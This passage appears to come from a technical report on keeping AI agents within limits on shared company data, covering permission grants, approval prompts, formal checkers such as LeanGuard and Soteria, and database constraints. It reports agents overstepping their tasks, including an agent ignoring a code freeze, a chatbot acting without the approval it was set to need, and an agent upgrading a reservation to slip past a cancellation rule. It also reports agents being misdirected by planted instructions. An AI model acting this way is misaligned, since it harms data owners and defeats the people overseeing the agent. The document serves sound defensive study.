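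Ordinary pressures are a greater danger to the orders table than planted instructions. Agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped more often under these pressures, which Progent's tests did not include. Progent would block a forbidden deletion whatever had prompted it, but the first policy might not forbid it. If the model drafting the policy took "remove the duplicates" to include deleting rows, the agent would have that permission from the start. Monotonic confinement wouldn't help because the agent's permissions would not have expanded. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests can produce overly broad policies. It would be safer to draft the policy from the written goal, which forbids changes to the table, and to let the table's owner add a fixed prohibition.

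### What other permission systems offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals, including Progent, for letting users set limits on agents. Depending on the proposal, users write a policy in plain language, choose from options such as "always", "once" and "never", or write structured rules. Some systems use a model to derive their internal rules, either by predicting them from the user's request or by translating a policy the user has written. Others translate the policy with ordinary code or use it unchanged. To enforce the rules, some systems rely on a model's judgement, others use code, and a few ask the user about each action.

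Twelve proposals keep the user's effort low, 11 have a formal specification and 12 enforce policies deterministically. Five combine low effort with deterministic enforcement, and two combine low effort with a formal specification, but none fully combines all three. This is probably because low-effort proposals usually rely on plain language or prediction, and turning either into exact rules requires a model.

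Michael and Roesner classify Progent as formal and deterministic but not as low-effort. That seems a little harsh, since a model writes Progent's policies for each task. Still, a user who never reads those policies is relying on the model to have understood the request. Michael and Roesner consider a system with all three properties technically achievable. Such a system would be useful, but software enforces a formal rule just as strictly when the model has misunderstood the user.

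Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later, and none includes a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Nearly all are designed to guard against an agent that makes mistakes or follows planted instructions, and only one considers malicious users of a shared system. The proposals focus on protecting the agent's own user, but a company with shared data also has to protect everyone else who relies on that data.

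In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also examined five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork and Codex. These mostly either asked the user for permission very often or left the decision to a model that the user had little control over. With a tool set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, and said it had inferred permission from the request. Users of Claude Cowork could not withdraw access to a folder within a session. Such details change quickly, so a company should test the settings of the version it uses.

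### Asking people to approve actions

An approval prompt protects data only if the person reads it and can judge the action. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. All respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so they may be less careful in practice than they reported.

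Participants' preferences fit the principle of least privilege. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant access if it was read-only, and 81.3% if it had clear bounds. Most were less willing to let an agent delete files (69.2%) or do something that didn't match the task (67.3%). 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but a company can't follow that rule if it wants an agent to analyse its customers' orders. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed other projects too.

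According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command in its text. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, a model, blocked 89% of the same commands.

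Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless. But approval fatigue would explain why they became less careful as the session went on, while the low stakes would not.

In an earlier test on 52 oversteps from real sessions, the automatic reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

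Users could avoid many prompts by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved or refused each action. A second group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. A third group approved or refused only the actions that a model referred to them.

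People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the oversteps, while those who set rules blocked only 39.6%. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision open. They then approved two-thirds of the oversteps the agent asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action. Yan's data don't explain the difference, but perhaps people who have just set rules assume that anything they see has already passed a check. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the assignment was not entirely random.

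The few "never" rules blocked all 31 oversteps they covered. For the orders table, this favours forbidding deletion outright over asking the user each time. Prompts can then be rare enough that people read them. Past approvals are a poor basis for the rules because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure more than preference, as *Let the Agent Do It?* warns.

### A grant for the orders task

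The revised goal for the orders is to produce an average and a separate table with one row per order. The company can turn this goal into the following grant.

| Item | Text of the grant |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent uses its own account, on behalf of the user who made the request. |
| Read | All rows and columns of the orders table. |
| Create | One new table, named orders_clean. |
| Existing data | No adding, changing or deleting anything in the orders table, the revenue dashboard or any other existing data. |
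| Other tools | None. |
| Expiry | When the agent reports its result, or after one hour. |

Database permissions and a Progent rule enforce this. The database lets the agent's account read the orders table and create tables in an empty area set aside for it. Databases often give permission to create tables in a whole area, not just one named table, so the Progent rule restricts the name to orders_clean. The agent's account can't delete orders even if the user's can. The next table shows how the grant applies to some actions the agent might take.

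| What the agent tries to do | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Delete the 40 surplus rows from the orders table | Blocked |
| Correct misspelt customer names in the orders table | Blocked |
| Rebuild the revenue dashboard | Blocked |
| Create orders_clean with 960 rows and report $56.25 | Allowed |
| Create orders_clean with 920 rows and report $50.00 | Allowed |

The agent can't change the billing team's rows, even if it has misread "remove" or nobody has told it about the refunds. But the user may still get the wrong average. The agent reads the orders table and creates orders_clean whether it produces $50.00 or $56.25, so neither the database nor Progent would block it. A narrower grant wouldn't solve this, because an agent that can read every amount and write a new table can also leave out the wrong orders.

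## Checking actions and plans against rules before they run

A faulty orders_clean table does little harm until other people use it. Suppose the company now wants its teams to use the table and gives the agent a tool for publishing it. The agent should publish the table only after the table has passed the checks. A permission for the tool can't express this condition, because the call looks the same whether or not the checks have passed.

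Whether an action should be allowed can also depend on the current state of the data. An airline's agent needs permission to cancel reservations, but it should not cancel one after the passenger has flown. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) observed in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that an agent in a widely used benchmark can do this, because the rule appears only in its prompt and no code enforces it.

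### Preconditions and temporal rules

A precondition is a condition that must hold just before a call runs, such as "the passenger has not flown yet". A temporal rule concerns the order of events: something must have happened before a call, or must happen after it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, express one of the airline's rules in roughly this form:

∀ *c* : Cancel. ∃ *c*′ : CheckNotFlown. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c*′.result = true.

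In words, for every call *c* that cancels a reservation, there must be an earlier call *c*′ that checked the same reservation and found that none of its flights had been flown. (The symbol ≺ means "happened before".) If the reservations didn't have to match, a check on any other reservation would satisfy the rule.

He and colleagues used 98 rules for three benchmarks, and some of the rules concern databases. Before an agent inserts or updates a row, it must look up the table's structure. A command that deletes rows must contain a WHERE clause, which restricts the deletion to rows that meet a condition. This second rule can be checked without knowing the agent's earlier actions. It wouldn't help the billing team, though, because an agent that deletes only the 40 surplus rows would use a WHERE clause to select them. Another rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Blocking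 single calls can't enforce this rule, because the required read comes after the write.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an earlier system that also has a language for temporal rules and applies them while the model is generating a tool call. But relatively few requirements may need temporal rules. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for agents in customer service, cars and medicine, and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple checks, mostly comparing a call's arguments with the data, and the other five needed temporal rules or a record of where data had flowed.

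The airline rule suggests why, because it stops being temporal and becomes a precondition if the cancellation tool itself looks up whether anyone has flown. Having the tool do this is also safer on shared data, since the agent's own lookup may be out of date. Temporal rules are still useful for events that the data don't record, such as an approval.

### Deriving rules from possible harms

Someone has to think of the rules, and even people who design safety tests often don't write any. Of the 80 agent security and safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% gave the agent no requirements. Another 24% gave only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

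Safety engineers in fields such as aviation use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find rules systematically. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents. Analysts list everyone the agent's work affects, including people who never use the agent. They write down what each person values, what losing it would mean, and what system behaviour could cause that loss. They then turn the losses worth preventing into requirements, and the requirements into rules that software can check.

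In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a calendar agent moves a meeting because its user has a medical appointment, and emails a colleague the reason. To prevent this loss of privacy, they require that such emails contain no private information unless the user authorises it. Enforcing this requires a label on each piece of data for who may see it, so that software can block an email containing anything its recipient may not see. They tested their rules with Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of actions up to a fixed length for a violation. It found leaks without the rules but none with them. The test used a mathematical model rather than a working agent, and the rules depend on the labels being correct.

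For the orders table, the list of affected people would include the billing team. If the analysts asked that team what it needs from the table, they would learn about the refunds.

STPA also asks how each action could cause harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four possibilities, which apply to publishing orders_clean as follows:

- The action doesn't happen. Other teams continue to count repeated rows.
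- The action itself is harmful. The agent publishes a faulty version.
- The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The agent publishes before the owner has approved.
- The action lasts for the wrong length of time. An old version stays published after someone corrects the orders.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied the method to an AI tool that assists with safety analysis. One hazard it found was a report being emailed before validation errors were resolved.

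A model can do much of this work, but it produces more requirements than anyone will read. Hong and colleagues used an automated STPA tool on an agent for medical records and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They shortened the list by sampling and merging, which was reasonable for their study but could discard an important rule in practice. A company would do better to start with the losses it considers most serious.

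### LeanGuard: checking each call

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a system that checks every tool call just before it runs. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a language in which people can also prove theorems about their programs. Each call goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes an ordinary tool call, and LeanGuard holds it back.
2. A piece of code called an adapter reads the current data and collects the facts that the policy needs. Text that the agent has read or written doesn't count as evidence, so a note saying "the customer has approved" has no effect.
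3. LeanGuard evaluates the policy using the call, these facts and a log of earlier events.
4. If the policy allows the call, LeanGuard logs it and then runs it. Otherwise the agent receives a refusal.

LeanGuard logs a call before running it so that the agent can't, for example, repeat a payment while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>k</sub> are the permits that apply in a situation *s*, *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>m</sub> the requirements and *f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f*<sub>n</sub> the prohibitions, then LeanGuard allows the call exactly when

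(*p*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) ∨ … ∨ *p*<sub>k</sub>(*s*)) ∧ (*r*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) ∧ … ∧ *r*<sub>m</sub>(*s*)) ∧ ¬(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) ∨ … ∨ *f*<sub>n</sub>(*s*)) ∧ no error occurs.

So at least one permit and every requirement must hold, and no prohibition may apply. The condition about errors covers missing data. If an order had no recorded status, a poorly written program might treat "the order is not cancelled" as true.

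Rules can refer to the log with three operators: "previous" (the last relevant event), "once" (some earlier event) and "since" (a condition has held continuously since an event). With "since", a company could require that nobody has changed a table since it passed its checks. A user's confirmation covers one exact call on the data as it was when the user confirmed, and it can be used only once.

After LeanGuard refuses a call, it can name the broken rule and give a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". It can also search for a similar call that the policy would allow. Suppose 60 of an account's budget of 100 is already spent and the agent proposes to spend another 70. If the task permits a smaller amount, the search can propose 40, with a proof that the policy allows it.

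#### What enforcement cost

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. They wrote 45 rules to express the parts of the benchmark's policies that software can enforce. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 tasks once in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Forbidden calls that ran | Tasks completed |
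|---|---|---|
| No guard | At least 33 | 72.7% |
| LeanGuard, refusal without explanation | 0 | 68.9% |
| LeanGuard, refusal with feedback | 0 | 70.9% |

The 33 calls occurred in 28 of the 1,390 unguarded runs. Seventeen broke a temporal rule and 14 broke a rule about the current state. The true number may be higher, because the researchers couldn't reconstruct whether customers had consented. LeanGuard runs only the calls that its policy allows, so the zeros follow from its design. The main question was how much enforcement would interfere with legitimate work.

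Task success fell significantly when refusals were unexplained (p = 0.007) but did not change significantly when they came with feedback (p = 0.21). Enforcement with feedback may still reduce success on some tasks. Success fell by 7.9 percentage points on the shop tasks and rose by about 2.5 points in each of the other two areas. When the researchers ran one model four times on each task in the benchmark's official test set, its success rate on the shop tasks fell by 11.9 points. A rule that let agents modify each order only once may have contributed. It was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls.

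Feedback raised the share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. These shares are low partly because many of the actions could not be done properly. Of 1,613 refusals, 153 were for actions the policy forbids and 191 were for actions the agent had already taken.

The repair search has only been tested offline. Sankar and colleagues ran it on the 252 refusals that a change of arguments might fix, and it found an allowed call for 88 of them, in a median of two milliseconds. Most of these repairs redirected a refund to the original payment method. Others switched the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card. The customer may not want to pay by card, and the proof shows only that the policy allows it.

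The researchers also ran Progent on the same tasks. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.6% of runs with Progent and 2.0% of runs with no guard, a difference that was not significant. Of the 41 forbidden calls that ran under Progent, 23 broke temporal rules and 13 broke rules about state. Conditions on a tool's name and arguments can't express either kind of rule. The comparison favours LeanGuard because LeanGuard's rules defined which calls were forbidden.

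In a second benchmark, DTap, attackers try to misdirect the agent. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the researchers gave the agents no permission to write. On telecom tasks, which rarely need writes, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while ordinary task completion stayed at about 75%. In every attack that still succeeded, the harm was in the agent's text, such as a misreported bill. Similarly, a rule about tool calls can't stop an agent from telling its user that the average order value is $50.00.

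### Soteria: verifying the plan first

A system that checks one call at a time can block an agent when it has already done half the work and has no good way to continue. Soteria, which appeared in November 2026 like LeanGuard, therefore checks a whole plan before any tool runs. The model writes the plan as a kind of flowchart in a small programming language. Each step calls at most one tool, and conditions on the results determine the next step. The automated prover Dafny then checks three properties:

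- **Tool preconditions.** Every call meets the conditions in the tool's description. For example, a payment must be a positive amount.
- **Progress.** The plan can't get stuck. If one branch covered bookings less than 24 hours old and the other covered bookings more than 24 hours old, the plan would get stuck at exactly 24 hours.
- **Policy compliance.** Every possible path through the plan satisfies every rule.

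He and colleagues give the example of a plan for cancelling a reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking, and cancels if at most 24 hours have passed. It can't get stuck, but it never checks whether the passenger has flown. Dafny's proof uses a log of the calls on each path through the plan. The log for the path that ends in a cancellation contains no such check, so the proof fails. Soteria then sends the broken rule to the model, which writes a new plan, up to eight times. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the one for which Dafny proved the most.

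The agent may depart from the plan, so a monitor also checks each call at run time. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and blocks the call if the extended record would break a rule. The agent can then check the plan for another way forward. After a call, the monitor ends the run if the result doesn't satisfy the tool's postcondition. At the end of the task, it checks for unfulfilled duties, such as reading back a file. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan.

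#### How Soteria compared with other guardrails

He et al. ran four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark, which involve files, documents and terminals. They compared Soteria with agents that had no guardrail and with three other guardrail systems. One used a model to judge each call, and the other two used rules at run time.

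Soteria's runs contained no violations, while the best of the other systems kept 93% of runs free of violations. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without a violation, first for the best alternative and then for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
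| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not conflict. The retail results support this. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 made the change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, and often handed the customer to a person. With a plan that named the change, it always made it. But on Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria. Counting runs with violations, it completed 18.6% of tasks with Soteria and 30.2% without a guardrail.

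The gains are also less certain than they appear in the table. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the rule-based system AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria was limited to three attempts at each plan in these runs. It still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run of 50 tasks.

The monitor prevented most of the violations. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan and 12 with a verified plan built from reusable parts. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero and raised success from 50% to 60%. The monitor was not tested without a plan, so it isn't clear how much the plan contributes.

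Planning can also make a task more expensive. An airline task run on GPT-5.4-mini cost about 12.5 cents with Soteria, compared with 3.1 cents without a guardrail, because the model writes a new plan after each customer message. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and they cost less with Soteria than without a guardrail on all four models.

### ActGov: reducing the history to a few facts

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the history of actions with a fixed set of facts, each with a few possible values. One fact records whether the agent is still waiting for an approval, and another records where an argument came from. The number of combinations is finite, so before the agent starts, a solver can check all of them for any that the rules would allow but a safety condition forbids. At run time, ordinary code applies the rules to the current facts.

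The facts used to check a rule must be specific enough to distinguish the cases that matter. Before the agent publishes orders_clean, for example, the fact to check is "this version has passed the checks". "A version has passed the checks" is too coarse, because the agent may have changed the table since that version passed.

Code computes some of the facts the rules use, but a model extracts others from text, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model gets this wrong, the rules will return the wrong verdict consistently.

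In tests with four models on the AgentDyn benchmark, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of runs with ActGov and 3.6% to 11.1% without it. The rules didn't transfer well between benchmarks. On AgentDyn tasks without an attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 76.7% without ActGov, 60.0% with rules developed for AgentDyn, and only 10.0% with rules developed for another benchmark. Like Progent's tests, these tests covered only planted instructions, not ordinary pressures.

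### What the proofs establish

LeanGuard's main theorem is that any call its checking program allows satisfies the formal policy, whatever the log contains. Soteria's proofs show that every path through a fully verified plan satisfies the rules. Neither result covers the model's reasoning or whether the rules express what the company wants.

Soteria's proofs assume that tools behave as described. If a tool for creating a table also refreshes a dashboard, and its description doesn't mention this, the proof doesn't cover the refresh. The monitor would detect the refresh only if the tool's result contradicted the description. Soteria also rejects plans with loops, because its proof method can't handle them.

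LeanGuard's guarantee depends on the recorded state, so it holds only if the adapter reports the data correctly, the consent records are correct, and every call that matters passes through LeanGuard. In the τ²-bench tests, a model produced the consent records in place of a real confirmation screen, and it made some mistakes.

Soteria's rules often rely on the agent's earlier lookups, which can be out of date when other people write to the same data. For example, one retail rule allows a change to an order if an earlier lookup showed the order as pending. If a colleague ships the order after the lookup, a call to change it still satisfies the rule. LeanGuard reads the data again before each call, which leaves less time for such changes but doesn't by itself prevent them.

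The translation from natural language is the least certain step. In both projects, a model drafted the formal rules and people corrected them, and no proof would reveal a mistranslated or missing rule. He et al. also corrected and added rules while auditing their results, so "no violations" means Soteria broke none of the rules in the final list.

A correctly translated rule may still have a loophole. In one unguarded run, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The airline allows cancellation in business class, so the agent upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled it. He et al. call this an unintended workaround. Soteria would have blocked that cancellation, but only because the agent had not checked whether any of the flights had been flown. As published, the airline rules would still allow an agent to upgrade the reservation, look it up again, confirm that no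 flights had been flown and then cancel it.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to verify that the steps of a workflow fit together, on the stronger assumption that the model does each step correctly whenever that step's preconditions hold. Passing the check therefore shows that the workflow is consistent with its specification, but not that a particular run will succeed. A workflow that fails the check may still produce a correct answer.

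### Reviewers that use a model

A second model can also review each call before it runs and apply rules that code can't. Hong and colleagues list four kinds: rules about tone, rules against invented information, rules about the steps of a conversation, and rules that depend on common sense, such as what counts as an explicit request.

The LeanGuard experiments show how the two approaches complement each other. Sankar and colleagues had a model review completed runs against the benchmark's original policies. The model objected to 88 runs in which LeanGuard had allowed every call. Some objections were justified because they concerned requirements that nobody had translated into Lean, such as not transferring a customer to a human agent too early. Others were wrong because the model lacked facts that LeanGuard had. For example, it objected to 18 activations of roaming although the system's records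 showed that the phone line was abroad.

A model may also give different verdicts on the same case. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) gave five models the same policy and the same record of an agent's actions several times, with randomness set to its minimum. Depending on the model, 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs of verdicts disagreed. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front, without changing its meaning, flipped a further 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts for three of the four smaller models. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave conflicting verdicts on identical text 6.3% of the time, and such rewording did not raise that rate.

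Some model reviewers are more consistent on other tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 runs eight times on whether the agent had disclosed that its work was incomplete. All eight verdicts matched for 91.1% of the runs, although matching verdicts can still be wrong.

In the Soteria study, the reviewer reduced violations on the airline tasks from 29 to 23 with GPT-5.4-mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, there were 11 violations with or without the reviewer.

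*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends checking with both code and a model, but never letting the model's approval override a rejection by code. This keeps the guarantee for rules that code can check, and the model can still flag a call that satisfies all those rules.

### A publishing rule for the cleaned orders

For the orders, the company adopts the rule "publish only the version that passed the checks and that the owner approved". The owner is the finance department. In the notation of the airline rule, this becomes:

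Before an agent publishes a version, the checks must have run and passed on that same version, and an owner must have approved it.

A version is a fingerprint that software computes from the table's contents, so any change to the table creates a new version. The checking program records the check results, and the owner records approval on a separate screen. The agent can't write to either record. The next table applies the rule to three sequences, each ending when the agent tries to publish.

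| Events before the agent tries to publish | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent creates version A with 960 rows. A passes the checks. The owner approves A. The agent tries to publish A. | Allowed |
| The agent creates version A with 920 rows. A fails the checks. The owner approves A anyway. The agent tries to publish A. | Blocked, because A has not passed the checks |
| The agent creates version A with 960 rows. A passes the checks. The owner approves A. The agent corrects some customer names, which creates version B, and tries to publish B. | Blocked, because B has neither passed the checks nor received approval |

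The versions have to match because a looser rule, "publish only after a successful check and an approval", would have allowed the last sequence.

LeanGuard would evaluate this rule when the agent tried to publish, but Soteria could find a problem earlier. If the agent's plan said to publish the table with a warning whenever the checks failed, Dafny would reject the plan before the agent created anything.

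After the third sequence, the agent would get feedback to run the checks on version B and ask the owner again. B would pass because the company's checks don't cover customer names. The owner would then have to decide about the names, so the approval screen should show what has changed since version A.

The rule allows the checks and the approval to happen in either order. If the owner should see the results before deciding, the company can add the condition *c* ≺ *a* for the same version. A more serious limitation is that the rule applies only to calls that pass through the monitor, so a colleague can bypass it by copying the 920-row draft into the shared area with a database command.

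## Storing the rules with the data

A rule that the database itself enforces, called an integrity constraint, would also apply to the colleague's command. The database tests the rule on every write, whether from an agent, a colleague or a scheduled program.

### Why rules elsewhere don't reach every writer

Most databases hold only the simplest rules about their data. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) explain in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* that databases enforced rules spanning several rows or tables slowly or not at all, so over time those rules moved into application code, the programs staff use to enter and change data. This worked as long as programmers reviewed that code and every change passed through it. Agents now often write SQL from the table definitions alone, run it once and discard it. Rules that exist only in an application have no effect on that SQL.

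A rule in a prompt reaches only the agents that receive the prompt, and they may ignore it, as Replit's agent ignored the code freeze. An agent that tries to follow the rule still has to turn it into correct SQL for every task.

### What constraints, contracts and tests check

An integrity constraint limits what a table may contain at any time. A data contract describes a table's structure, and software checks the table against it when one pipeline step passes the table to the next. A data-quality test examines the contents of a finished table, for example by comparing its row count with that of its source.

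People use these terms loosely, especially "data contract". In *AI-Driven Generation of Data Contracts in Modern Data Engineering Systems* (2025), a data contract is an agreement between a dataset's producers and users on its structure and meaning. The contracts in *Shift schema drift left* (2026) cover only structure and leave out valid ranges, allowed values and uniqueness.

The *Constraints* page of PostgreSQL's official documentation lists the kinds of constraint the database supports. The examples in the last column apply them to the orders.

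| Constraint | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NOT NULL | A value in the column | Every order has an amount. |
| CHECK | A condition on a single row | The amount is greater than zero. |
| UNIQUE | No repeated values | No invoice number occurs twice. |
| Primary key | A value that is unique and never missing | Every row of orders_clean has its own order number. |
| Foreign key | A matching row in another table | Every refund points to an existing row of the orders table. |
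| Exclusion | No two rows that conflict under a chosen comparison | No customer has two discounts for overlapping dates. |

A CHECK constraint passes when its condition is either true or unknown, so "amount > 0" accepts an order with no amount unless the column is also NOT NULL. A CHECK also can't refer to other rows, so it can't enforce conditions such as "at most five orders per customer".

A uniqueness constraint on the order number would have kept the 40 surplus rows out of the orders table. The company can't add one now without removing those rows, which the billing team needs. But a foreign key could protect them. Suppose the company gives every row a unique ID, and the billing team keeps a table of refunds due in which each refund points to the surplus row behind it. By default, the database would then block the deletion of any surplus row that a refund points to. An agent that tried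 to delete one would get an error, even if it knew nothing about the refunds. The foreign key should not use the CASCADE option, which would delete the refund records along with the rows.

### Two models write SQL for six rules

Kalumin and Deshpande tested whether models can enforce rules that a database doesn't. They used a database of students, instructors and course content, and chose six rules that its table definitions didn't include. Four required IDs, names and email addresses to be unique across several tables. Another limited each instructor to five advisees, and the last required everyone with the same role to have the same access profile.

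For each of the six rules, they described one specific insertion or update and had GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each write the SQL five times. They did this both without mentioning the rules and with all six in the prompt, which gave 60 responses in each condition.

Without the rules, none of the 60 responses included a check. The limit of five advisees was impossible to guess, but a careful programmer might have checked whether an ID was already in use without being told to.

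With the rules stated, the responses varied:

- 40 added a condition to the write, so that a violation changed no rows and raised no error.
- 15 checked the rule first and raised an error if the write would break it.
- 4 had no check at all.
- 1 was empty.

The 40 silent responses would keep some bad data out, but an agent that doesn't check how many rows changed may report an update that never happened. The SQL also became much longer. For one of the ID rules, the average rose from 16 words to 153, and somebody would have to review all of them.

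This probe was small, with two models and one scenario per rule. Kalumin and Deshpande looked for concurrency faults by reading the SQL, not by running it with several writers at once. The probe is still good evidence that putting a rule in the prompt doesn't reliably produce correct enforcement.

### Two writers and one free place

A check can be correct when one writer acts alone and fail when two act at the same time. Suppose an instructor has four advisees, and two agents each try to add a student. Both first count the advisees.

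| First agent | Second agent | Advisees stored |
|---|---|---|
| Counts four, so there is room for one more | | 4 |
| | Counts four, so there is room for one more | 4 |
| Adds a student | | 5 |
| | Adds a student | 6 |

Each agent followed the rule, but the instructor now has six advisees. Moving the check into a trigger, which is code that the database runs on each write, doesn't prevent this. Under PostgreSQL's default settings, a trigger's query can't read a row that another writer has added but not committed, so both triggers may count four advisees.

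#### Serializable transactions

PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* describes Serializable, the strictest setting for transactions. It guarantees that concurrent transactions have the same effect as running them one at a time in some order. If the two agents ran one after the other, the second would count five advisees and stop. No order leads to six, so the database lets one transaction finish and cancels the other with an error. The agent whose transaction was cancelled must then start again from the count, not just repeat the insertion.

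According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Serializable*, a transaction that would do the right thing if it ran alone will also do so in any mix with other serializable transactions. The guarantee therefore doesn't help if the SQL has no check or if another writer uses a weaker isolation level. The count and the insertion must also be in the same transaction, so an agent that counts in one transaction, thinks, and then inserts in another gets no protection.

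In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in PostgreSQL on 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. They forced another writer's change to occur between the check and the write. With a separate check, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. Using serializable transactions or putting the condition in the write statement itself reduced this to zero. The median time was 0.68 milliseconds for the serializable version and 0.19 milliseconds for the single statement, both negligible compared with a model's response time.

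Such collisions are much rarer when nobody forces them. With up to 16 writers changing data at random times, a separate check just before the write let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes. Without a check, the figure reached 66.0%, because the data often changed while the agent was thinking. So even an imperfect check right before the write prevents most unsafe writes, but when many agents share a table, one will eventually get through.

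#### Locks

In the probe, some responses locked whole tables, which closes the gap but makes everyone else wait to write to them. One response locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row.

Others locked only the instructor's row. This lets other instructors' advisees change in the meantime, but it works only if every writer takes the same lock. Another response to the same request updated the data without taking any lock, so this one would not have stopped it. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem when an agent deleted a file while another writer was adding a reference to it. A check for references failed in all 100 overlapping trials, but succeeded in all 100 once both writers had to lock the file's record first. The lock raised the median deletion time from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

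For agents, the larger problem may be wasted work by the model. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) tested several GPT-4o agents sharing data. In a task where one agent edited and another reviewed, both locking and a form of conflict detection discarded the reviewer's change in every session, after the model had produced it.

### Constraint indexes

Databases can already enforce uniqueness quickly because they keep an index, a sorted list of the values in use, and lock the relevant entry when someone adds a value. Kalumin and Deshpande extend this idea to rules that cover several rows or tables. Their constraint index keeps just enough information in memory to test one rule, such as a running count for each instructor to test the limit on advisees.

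When an agent adds an advisee, the database goes through these steps:

1. It locks the instructor's entry, leaving other instructors' entries free.
2. It checks that the count is below five.
3. It raises the count and notes how to undo this.
4. It changes the table itself.
5. It keeps both changes if the transaction succeeds and reverses both if it fails.

If two agents compete for the last place, the second waits at the first step, then finds a count of five and gets an error.

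Kalumin and Deshpande built a prototype for PostgreSQL and measured it with 256 clients writing at once to a database of about 5.7 million records. These are the results for the limit on advisees.

| Method | Transactions per second | Safe with concurrent writers? |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 49,200 | No |
| Triggers that query the tables | 37,600 | No |
| Extra tables of counts, with triggers | 25,200 | Yes |
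| Constraint index | 38,700 | Yes |

The constraint index kept 79% of the unrestricted speed and was about as fast as the unsafe triggers. When constraint indexes enforced all the rules in a workload, they kept 79% to 99% of the unrestricted speed. They were 1.09 to 2.41 times as fast as the best safe alternative.

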